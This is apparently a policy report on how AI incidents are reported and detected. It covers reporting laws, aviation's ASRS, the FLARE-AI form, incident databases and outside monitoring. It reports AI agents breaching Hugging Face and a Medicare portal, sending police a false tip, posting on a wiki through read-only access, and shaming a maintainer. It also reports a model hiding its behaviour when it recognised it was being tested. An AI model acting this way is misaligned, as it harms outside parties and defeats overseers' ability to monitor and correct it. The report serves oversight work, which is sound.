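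A member company would first report an incident or near miss to the exchange in confidence, and affected organisations would get prompt notice. The draft's deadlines include 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Members would also have to preserve detailed records of what went wrong (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). Analysts would then review the whole system around the failure, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people running it. If a failure kept recurring, the exchange could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. No single vendor could control the findings, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

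SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. Its 72-hour deadline was therefore not binding then.

The draft's emphasis on near misses makes sense for agents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, nobody publishes it, although other organisations running similar systems could learn from it. The public would benefit indirectly. A pharmacy that belonged to SAFE might hear about a fault in its agent within three days, but its customers would depend on the pharmacy to tell them.

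### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows what these arrangements produced in a serious case. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack and the company's discovery of its own role. The public learned the rest in stages:

- **11–13 July:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses that an autonomous agent has attacked it. The public does not yet know whose agent it was.
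- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses this publicly.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports on the attack.

OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to GovAI. In California, officials said that the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

The wording of SB 53 helps explain that conclusion. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and no account of the breach mentions either. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as catastrophic conduct, but only in connection with more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The deception clause leaves the most room for argument because it doesn't require injury, but breaking into another company isn't enough to meet it. Officials would have had to find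 that the agents deceived OpenAI itself to get round its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's law would probably have made no difference had it been in force, because its definitions are the same as California's. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July would have come before either deadline. Counting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack before OpenAI did, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a developer would disclose an attack that its victim hadn't noticed.

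### The Medicare portal and other late notices

The delay was much longer when an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article is an opinion piece by an executive at Mitiga, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject.

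Twelve weeks is a long time for a government agency not to know about a breach. That includes both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell Australia. A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between noticing and telling.

On 18 July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic detected it 72 days later, in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Nearly all the delay came before detection, so even New York's 72-hour reporting rule would have saved very little time, while better monitoring would have saved more. An outside body could also have helped if the police had known where to send a suspicious tip for checking.

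The TechRadar article also criticises the federal practices for being written with developers in mind. The guidance mainly addresses companies that train or evaluate agents, but Hugging Face, Services Australia and the other organisations affected were doing neither when the incidents happened.

### Should developers have to report more?

GovAI's September 2026 brief argues that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported, investigated or used to improve safety. Its main evidence is that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and developers' own announcements. The EU's rules did lead to a notification in the Hugging Face case, but they do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

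The brief makes seven recommendations. Policymakers should extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They should require independent investigations of cases that are serious enough, better attribution of agents, and preservation of data. They should try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan repairs, and someone should check that they make the repairs and that the lessons reach other companies.

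California's law already covers some internal incidents. Its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes development as well as deployment. The law excludes far more incidents because of its harm threshold than because of the stage at which they occur, so adding near misses to the reporting rules would probably change more in California than adding training runs. None of the seven recommendations would itself require anyone to warn the public, and an alert service would still need access to what the regulators learned.

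Wider duties would also cost companies and the state money. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their less heavily trained models. Officials would also have more reports to read, and could easily leave a serious case unread among thousands of trivial ones. The volume could be large, since OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. If California's office received 20,000 near misses a year and each took an hour to review, the work would occupy about a dozen full-time officials.

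A narrower duty, to report every agent incident that affected an outsider, could avoid most of that. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, puts the true number above 80, and says that about half reached an outside party. On those figures, the duty would have produced roughly 15 to just over 40 reports in four months, including Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip. Developers could report minor internal events as periodic totals.

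Self-incrimination is harder to deal with. A candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer observes that this could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to write as little as possible. To address this, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, an idea similar to GovAI's safe harbour pilots.

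Protection that removed all liability for reported incidents would give companies less reason to prevent them. Regulators could instead agree not to use a company's report as evidence, while remaining free to act on facts they established in other ways. They could also limit protection to companies that promptly tell those affected. A company in OpenAI's position would then lose protection if it discovered a breach and left an agency like Services Australia uninformed for weeks.

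## Collecting reports from users and researchers

Pilots and AI companies take much the same risk when they admit a mistake, because the authorities could use the admission as grounds for a penalty. American aviation has worked on this problem since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report errors and close calls. An outside body that wants people to report chatbot failures could copy much of this system.

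### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

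The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the collection of reports to NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its own power to punish would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA.

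Reporters also get some legal protection. Under the *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA does not use these reports, or anything derived from them, to punish people. The exceptions are reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

The FAA may still hear of a violation from someone else. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it.

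The protection seems to produce candid reports. In one report in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot described flying half a mile into controlled airspace at Monterey, California, for about a minute, after at least four radio calls to controllers had gone unanswered. The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace boundary and choosing a poor route, and also reported that radio reception south of Carmel had been bad for years. A pilot who feared a fine might not have reported either the mistakes or the radio problem.

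### How NASA turns reports into alerts

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They sort the report into a broad category and decide how urgently it needs attention. If several people have reported the same event, they combine the accounts into one record. If a report deserves closer study, an analyst codes the event under standard categories so that researchers can search for it, and may first phone the reporter to clear up a detail.

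The system is confidential, but NASA initially knows who the reporter is. The reporter's name and phone number are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof that the report was submitted on time. It keeps no copy of the strip unless the report concerns a crime or accident. NASA removes identifying details from the record, destroys the original and adds the record to a public database.

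When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alerting message to the organisation responsible. It sends an "Alert Bulletin" for time-critical hazards and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones. NASA can't order a repair, but its messages often lead to one. In 2023, after one such notice, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews wouldn't mistake a patch of pavement for an area in use. After another notice, the FAA discovered that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave conflicting information about a holding pattern.

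NASA sends these messages to airports, regulators and others who can act on them, so they are not public warnings. The public gets the database and a monthly newsletter of anonymised stories.

In June 2026, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 11,992 reports, or more than 500 every working day. It issued 35 alerts, roughly one for every 340 reports. In April it received fewer reports, 9,881, but issued 52 alerts, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). NASA has struggled to study so many reports in detail. In an older, undated InvestigateWest article, the system's then director said that funding had been flat since 1997 and that only about 20% of reports went through the full process.

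An outside body could adopt most of these habits, starting with the phone call, but it couldn't offer the same legal protection. NASA's promise works because the FAA agreed to it. A third party can keep a tester's name secret, but it can't stop a developer who identifies the tester from closing their account. Most chatbot users need less protection than pilots because, like the woman who took twelve tablets, they have broken no rule. She has more reason to worry about her medical privacy than about being punished.

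The body should also keep the original report longer than NASA does, because it will need the woman's conversation, with its identifier, as evidence. It could store her name separately, delete her name once nobody needs to call her again, and keep the conversation until the case is closed.

### The channels for AI failures

Nothing as established as ASRS exists for AI. Longpre and colleagues, in their survey of 12 reporting systems, looked at four forms run by or for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (which had two). They covered three security channels: CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities; the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA; and MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. The others were 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people who find flaws, and four collections that cover many companies' products. Between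 June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- People don't know where to report. Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew of CERT/CC or CISA.
- It is hard to tell what each channel accepts. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, for example, but its reward programme covers only three.
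- Forms collect different details and often leave out the ones that developers need.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect them.
- Few channels explain what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess.

The forms range in length from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's. Compulsory fields range from 4 on the Bugcrowd form to as many as 20 on CISA's. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database. Eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, and nine have a route to publication.

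Many of these channels are not meant for the woman with the painkiller. CERT/CC and the Anthropic, Google and Bugcrowd forms are for vulnerabilities, and a wrong dose without an attacker doesn't clearly count as one. Her best choice is probably the developer's form for complaints about content, if there is one. But a report there would reach only the developer, and the pharmacy chain that uses the same model might never hear of it.

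### The FLARE-AI form

In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a coordination centre that would receive standard reports and send them to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to do some of this with software. Its form has eight steps, and the first consists of three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

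The normal process stops if the answer to the question about child sexual abuse material is "yes". Otherwise, the answers about harm and intent determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions come next. The woman would therefore not have to describe an attacker's methods.

In the second step the reporter identifies the product and can leave contact details. Later questions cover the kind of harm, what happened, how to reproduce it and whether the reporter plans to publish. If the reporter selects a broad kind of harm, such as psychological harm, the form lists narrower ones. It also links to the chosen product's usage policies, so the reporter doesn't have to search for the rule that the answer may have broken. In the last step the reporter downloads the finished report, in a format that other organisations'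 software can read, and chooses who should receive it. The system suggests recipients based on the earlier answers and by default keeps no copy.

Much of this design is a compromise over length. The security researchers the team consulted wanted a short form and warned that too many compulsory questions would put people off. Developers wanted enough detail to reproduce the fault and send it to the right team. FLARE-AI has six compulsory fields and up to 30 in all, and accepts "unknown" as an answer to some technical questions. NASA's analysts can instead phone the reporter to ask for a missing detail, but this takes staff time and can't be done if the reporter is anonymous. In FLARE-AI, contact details are optional, with an explanation of why they help, which seems about right.

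The consultation also changed how the form measures severity. Academics pointed out that a subtle falsehood might do little harm to each reader but serious damage across millions. The form therefore has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society, and the wrong dose could rate highly on both.

It is unknown whether the design brings in more or better reports. Security researchers tried early versions by filing real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the parts that confused them. But the team has not yet compared the design's reporting rates or triage speed with those of existing forms, and most of the organisations it consulted were North American or European.

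FLARE-AI was also far from finished when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026. Visitors could complete the form and download a report, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Choosing any other organisation only added a name to a list.

FLARE-AI has a working connection to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating repairs, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Specialists there review each report and contact the affected companies if it merits action. They can also assign the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. That is useful for an attack that works on several companies' models, but less so for a model that gives a wrong dose. FLARE-AI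 does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. Anyone who uses it should keep the downloaded copy and ask each recipient to confirm that the report arrived.

### The painkiller answer as a report

Here is how the woman might report her case to the outside body, using questions similar to FLARE-AI's. The details are invented.

| Question | Her answer | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
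| Has harm already happened? | Yes | Moves the report up the queue |
| Could someone use this with bad intent? | Not that I can see | Skips the questions about attackers |
| Which product, and how did you reach it? | The chatbot, on its own website, in English | Tells testers where to repeat the question |
| Which model and version? | Unknown | The date can stand in for it |
| When and where? | 3 March, about 8.40 pm, Leeds | Narrows down the version and the local law |
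| What did you ask, and what was the answer? | How many of these tablets can I take in a day? It said twelve | Gives the exact words to test |
| What should the answer have been? | Eight, according to the packet | Lets a pharmacist check the claim |
| What happened next? | I took twelve a day for a week and spent the following week in hospital | Shows how serious the harm was |
| What evidence do you have? | The whole conversation, its ID and a photo of the packet | Allows a check against the developer's logs |
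| How often have you seen this? | Once. I only asked once | Stops anyone from reading the case as a failure rate |
| Who else knows? | My doctor | Prevents duplicate work |
| May we contact you and share this? | Yes, but don't give the company my name | Allows a follow-up call |

She could complete this form in about ten minutes. It has no question about the cause of the error, because she can't know it. FLARE-AI has an optional section on causes, but academics the team consulted doubted that outsiders could fill it in for closed systems.

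The report form should also include a question about who else knows of the failure. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has gone public or is about to, because it affects how urgently they must act. Of the forms surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's covered this.

The man with toothache got the same wrong answer but checked the packet, so he would report no harm, and his report would count as a hazard. It would still be equally good evidence of the flaw. A researcher who found the error by asking repeatedly could add the number of attempts and the number of wrong answers, which neither patient has. The outside body's form should therefore include an optional page for test results.

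### The public collections

Four collections gather AI failures from many companies, and each would treat the woman's case differently. This table is based mostly on the comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

| Collection | Who runs it | What it takes in | Main source | Compulsory fields / all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Its own editors | Alleged harms and near harms | Published accounts, especially news | 7 / 19 |
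| AIAAIC Repository | Independent researchers | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Material found or submitted by the public | 9 / 10 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Vulnerabilities and hazards, under security, ethics and performance | Cases that users submit | 6 / 13–19 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | The OECD | Incidents and hazards | Monitoring by the OECD | 7 / 29 |

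The OECD's field counts are for the reporting framework it designed alongside the monitor. According to the survey, the public could not yet use the framework as a form, though some countries, including the Netherlands, were using it to share information internally.

The AI Incident Database depends most clearly on the press. Anyone can submit a report, but its editors work from public documents. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it records publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether they are true. Editors accept or reject submissions under a growing set of rules. If a local newspaper wrote about the woman, they could add her case. If she had only her conversation and a hospital letter, they would probably have to wait until someone published them.

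Relying on press reports also limits how quickly an entry can appear. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected until late September, so no press-based collection could have listed it before then. In principle, AVID can list a case earlier because it takes reports directly from users, and it would accept the flaw even if nobody had been harmed.

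The AI Incident Database added just over sixty incidents across June and July 2025, about one a day, while aviation's ASRS now receives hundreds of reports a day. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since several press articles can describe one incident and most ASRS reports are minor. Still, a collection that grows by one case a day is unlikely to contain the first signs of a dosing error. The database is more useful as a historical record, which researchers can search to see whether chatbots have given dangerous medical advice before and what happened next.

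Sorting reports takes work, and some researchers have used language models for part of this work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared how eight models and two human experts classified reports from the AI Incident Database. An outside body could also use models to sort the reports it receives, but a person should read every report that mentions an injury.

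### Most failures go unreported

Medicine has long collected reports of drug side effects, but most cases still go unreported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported with the number that had probably occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure was between 82% and 98%.

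Suppose one in a hundred of the people who get the wrong dose becomes ill enough to see a doctor. With 2,000 wrong answers a day, that is 20 patients a day. If 94% of those cases went unreported, the outside body would hear of roughly one case a day nationwide. Some of those reports would describe the illness without mentioning the chatbot.

The true number would probably be even lower. Doctors know that drugs have side effects, and many know where to report them, but few would think to ask a patient where she got the idea to take twelve tablets. The patient may not suspect the chatbot either, because a wrong answer looks like a right one. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, who advised the FLARE-AI team, thinks it likely that many AI flaws have gone unreported because there was no formal structure for reporting them.

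A better form would help only those who already want to report. To reach the others, the outside body could ask pharmacists, poison-control centres and hospital doctors to add one question when a patient has taken too much of a medicine: "Where did you get the dose?" The pharmacy chain could add a "report this answer" button to its app and forward the reports. People who report also need to see that their effort mattered. NASA's newsletter prints the number of alerts it issued each month alongside the stories, and an AI service could easily do the same.

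Reporting is also uneven. English speakers with time to spare may report far more failures than people who use a chatbot because they can't easily see a doctor. A news story about the painkiller error could bring in hundreds of reports within a day, even if the developer had fixed the chatbot the week before. This is another reason not to treat the number of reports as a failure rate.

### Mistaken and malicious reports

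Most bad reports will probably be honest mistakes. A user may have misread the answer, or may have told the chatbot earlier in the conversation that her tablets were half the usual strength, which might make twelve tablets a reasonable answer. Reviewers could usually catch these mistakes by reading the whole conversation, but not from a screenshot of the last answer.

Screenshots are easy to fake. Anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser and take a picture of the result, and a competitor or an angry customer might do so. A conversation ID is better evidence, but only the developer can check it, and the developer has an interest in the outcome. If the developer won't help, the body collecting reports can ask the chatbot the same question, and should not publish the accusation in the meantime.

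NASA has a looser standard and does not verify ASRS reports, as it tells readers in its newsletter. That is acceptable for a message to an airport, which can send someone to check the runway. Atherton and McGregor want the AI Incident Database to keep allegations distinct from established facts, which is suitable for an archive. A public warning that names a company's product needs a stricter standard than either.

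Near-identical reports are another problem. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that small variations on one prompt could swamp a system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for exact copies. The outside body should link such reports but keep every original. NASA can safely merge two accounts of one near-collision because both describe the same event, but two people who were told the wrong dose had separate conversations. If one used the drug's brand name and the other its generic name, that difference might reveal what triggers the error.

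A store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. FLARE-AI largely avoids this by not storing reports centrally. An alert service can't do the same, because it has to compare cases over weeks or months. It could at least restrict access to anything an attacker could use, and remove health details from the copies that most of its staff see.

### Illegal material

Some evidence, most clearly child sexual abuse material, is illegal even to possess. Image and video generators can produce such material. A well-meaning user who uploads an example to a reporting form could be committing a crime, and so could the organisation that receives it. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this in its reporting process, though Google's programme pointed people to a separate channel for illegal content.

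The first step of the FLARE-AI form includes a question about such material, to catch these cases before anyone uploads a file. The form directs people who answer "yes" to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. Child-safety experts had recommended authorities such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. They also said that people might file such a case under "harm to children" or "human rights" and miss the warning, so the team made the warning appear for those categories too. Developers also wanted reporters to confirm at the end of the form that they had attached no such material.

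If an alert service refuses the report altogether, other organisations may never learn which model produced the material. Some of the experts suggested sending the evidence to the authorities and a separate, sanitised report to FLARE-AI. The sanitised report would name the model and record that someone had flagged a risk, but would include no prompts, images or free-text description. This is probably the better arrangement for an alert service, provided that lawyers in each country approve the wording. The form should also tell people not to repeat the prompt to check whether the model produces the material again.

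## Looking for failures without waiting for reports

Since most people who get the answer "twelve tablets" will never report it, the outside body has to look for failures itself. It can watch what people post about chatbots, ask the products the same questions every day, and search other websites for traces left by agents.

### Watching public posts

People who get a strange answer often post it online before they report it to anyone. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Over the next few days users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising bad ideas, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. Anyone searching social media that weekend could have noticed the problem.

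That failure was unusually easy to spot because it affected many conversations and users could recognise flattery without looking anything up. The painkiller error is much rarer, and only someone who checks the packet will notice it. The man with toothache might well post a screenshot, but the woman who believed the answer didn't know there was anything to report until she was in hospital.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has tried a more systematic search. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked on X for evidence of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four stages:

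1. **Collecting.** Software gathered posts that mentioned an AI system, used a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded 94.6% of them and left 183,420.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence out of nine. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when unsure. It gave 895 posts a score of five or more.
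4. **Merging.** Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared cases individually. That left 698 incidents.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly five, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about the post. One incident scored eight and none scored nine. In the incident that scored eight, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. The volunteer wrote about it, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, so the researchers had much more evidence than a screenshot.

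To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and nine language models rated the same posts three times each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts scored 0.70 against each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their combined ratings. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal rare mistakes, which matter a lot when a model reads 183,420. Wrongly passing one post in 400 would account for about half of the 895. The experts also rated the same screenshots as the models, so the test couldn't show whether the screenshots were genuine.

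Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore doesn't seem to explain the rise. More use of agents might, and without knowing how much agents were used, nobody can tell whether a typical agent had become any worse.

To adapt this search for the painkiller, the outside body could look for posts that combine a chatbot's name, the drug's brand or generic name, and an image or shared link. It would have to pay for access to the posts, models to sort them and someone to read the best leads. Automatic screening makes this affordable, because at ten seconds a post, one person would need about 9,400 hours to read everything Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected. They think such a search could produce signals within minutes of a post, far sooner than a database that relies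 on news stories.

### Bias, staged screenshots and privacy

People who post about AI failures on X are not representative of chatbot users. They tend to know a lot about AI, they have recognised the error, and they find it funny or alarming enough to share. An elderly customer whose pharmacy app tells them the wrong dose may meet none of these conditions. Like user reports, public posts can show that a failure exists but not how common it is.

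Some posts will be fake. A user can fake one without altering the text in a picture, by telling the chatbot to answer "twelve" to whatever comes next, asking about the tablets and cropping out the instruction. A public link to the conversation is better evidence because it shows the earlier messages, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider such links impossible to doctor. But preferences the user saved elsewhere might still have influenced the answer. The outside body should ask for the link and then test the question itself, as with any other report.

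Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to mark down jokes, memes, promotions and posts with too little context, but they accept that some false reports may remain. They compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Officials can't be sure every report is reliable, but the reports are useful when taken together.

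Privacy is hard to protect even when a post is public. The researchers removed usernames, display names and account numbers, and used only models that don't retain inputs for training. They also argue that people who post such conversations want others to examine them. That is reasonable for a programmer complaining that an agent deleted his files, but perhaps less so for a woman telling her friends why she was in hospital. If an alert quoted her post, removing her name wouldn't protect her, because anyone could search for the words and find her account. The outside body should ask before quoting someone's health details, and delete posts that don't lead to a finding.

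### Sampling Grok's images

Outsiders can avoid much of this bias when a product publishes its output. xAI's Grok posts images on X. After a new image feature launched on 29 December 2025, users had Grok make large numbers of sexualised pictures, many of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, could sample the images instead of counting complaints.

The CCDH examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and from this estimated a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000.

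If the 20,000 images were a random sample, chance alone would probably shift the estimated total by no more than about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images, with a reasonable range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification mistakes could matter more than sampling error. The Decoder describes the analysis as "AI-assisted", while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both may be true, if people checked the software's choices. If 5% of the images classed as sexualised were misclassified, the total would fall by 150,000, five times the likely sampling error.

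The definition was also broad. It covered sexual positions, bodily fluids and revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* says that the CCDH did not examine the original photos or the users' prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, so the figure of 3 million is not a count of victims. The Decoder gives a narrower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with the CCDH's 270,000 for men, women and children together, so the two estimates are closer than their totals suggest.

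Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to take action. The CCDH's estimate came after X's restrictions, too late to be a first warning, but its sample helped in checking the clean-up. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible in posts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that some images also remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. An alert could have included advice to ask for the removal of the image file as well as the post.

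### Asking the same questions every day

The chatbot gives its dosing answers in private, so outsiders can't sample them the way the CCDH sampled Grok's images. The outside body has to ask the questions itself, and keep asking them, because an update could introduce the flaw at any time.

A small programme might cover five products: the chatbot, the pharmacy's assistant and three competing chatbots. Before testing starts, a pharmacist writes ten questions that customers might ask about the painkiller and records the correct answer to each. Some questions use the brand name, others use the generic name, and a few mention toothache or a bad back. Every day, testers put each question to each product five times. They use the same website or app as the public, and start a new conversation each time with saved memories switched off.

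This produces 50 answers per product, or 250 a day. The testers save every conversation with its date and time. Software compares the doses with the pharmacist's list, and the pharmacist reads any answer that doesn't match. The team also agrees in advance what it will do next:

| Result | What the team does |
|---|---|
| All answers correct | Saves the conversations and repeats the test the next day |
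| One wrong answer that the pharmacist confirms | Asks that product the same question 100 more times the same day |
| A second wrong answer from that product within a week, including during the extra tests | Opens an investigation and tests other products that use the same model |
| Many missing answers or refusals | Checks whether the website, the account or the test has changed |

Agreeing on the rule beforehand makes it harder to dismiss an awkward result as a fluke or to announce a scandal over one odd answer. If the chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong, the daily test has a 64% chance of catching an error on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. After the first error, the 100 extra questions have an 87% chance of producing another.

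Rarer failures could go undetected for weeks. If one answer in a thousand were wrong, the daily test would have only about a 5% chance of finding an error each day, while a hundred users a day got the wrong dose.

At a minute per conversation, testing by hand would take a little over four hours a day, plus the pharmacist's time. Automated testing would take less staff time, but a company's terms may forbid it on the public website. Testing through the programming interface is easier to automate, but the answers may not match what customers see.

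A fixed list also can't reveal a problem nobody thought to test for. One weekly question presenting a terrible business plan might have caught the flattering ChatGPT update on the day it came out, but OpenAI later acknowledged that its own pre-release checks had included no specific test for flattery. If several people post complaints that a chatbot confuses adult and children's doses, the pharmacist can add a question about that the next morning. The original ten questions should stay the same so that the team can compare results from month to month.

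Developers could also train a model to pass a known list of questions, so the list should stay private. A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could do this and hide its real behaviour, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. An ordinary question about painkillers from an ordinary account gives a model few signs that it is being tested, which is another reason to use customers' wording.

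### Finding traces of agents

Agents may leave edits, messages and records of their requests on other people's websites, unlike chatbots that only answer questions. In 2026, outside researchers used these traces to discover several incidents that developers had not made public.

In late August, a small group of researchers discovered OpenAI's use of the German-language wiki DseWiki this way. After the Hugging Face breach, they looked for other places where agents might have written to the open web. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who heads the nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. Inc. Russia reported that they used a language model to simulate where such agents would go and settled on DseWiki, which had received ten edits in the 20 years before the agents arrived. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, counts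 about 18,000 agent posts.

OpenAI had apparently let the agents read the web but not post to it. But some old wikis accept edits through the same type of request that a browser sends to open a page, so agents with read-only access could still post. The wiki's administrator thought the messages were spam and deleted about 100 pages a day over five days, while the agents created about 400 a day.

Several clues pointed to OpenAI. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* reported that about half the agents had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and that much of the traffic in the server logs came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the activity also stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site.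 No single clue was conclusive, but together they made a strong case, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the researchers published it. The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

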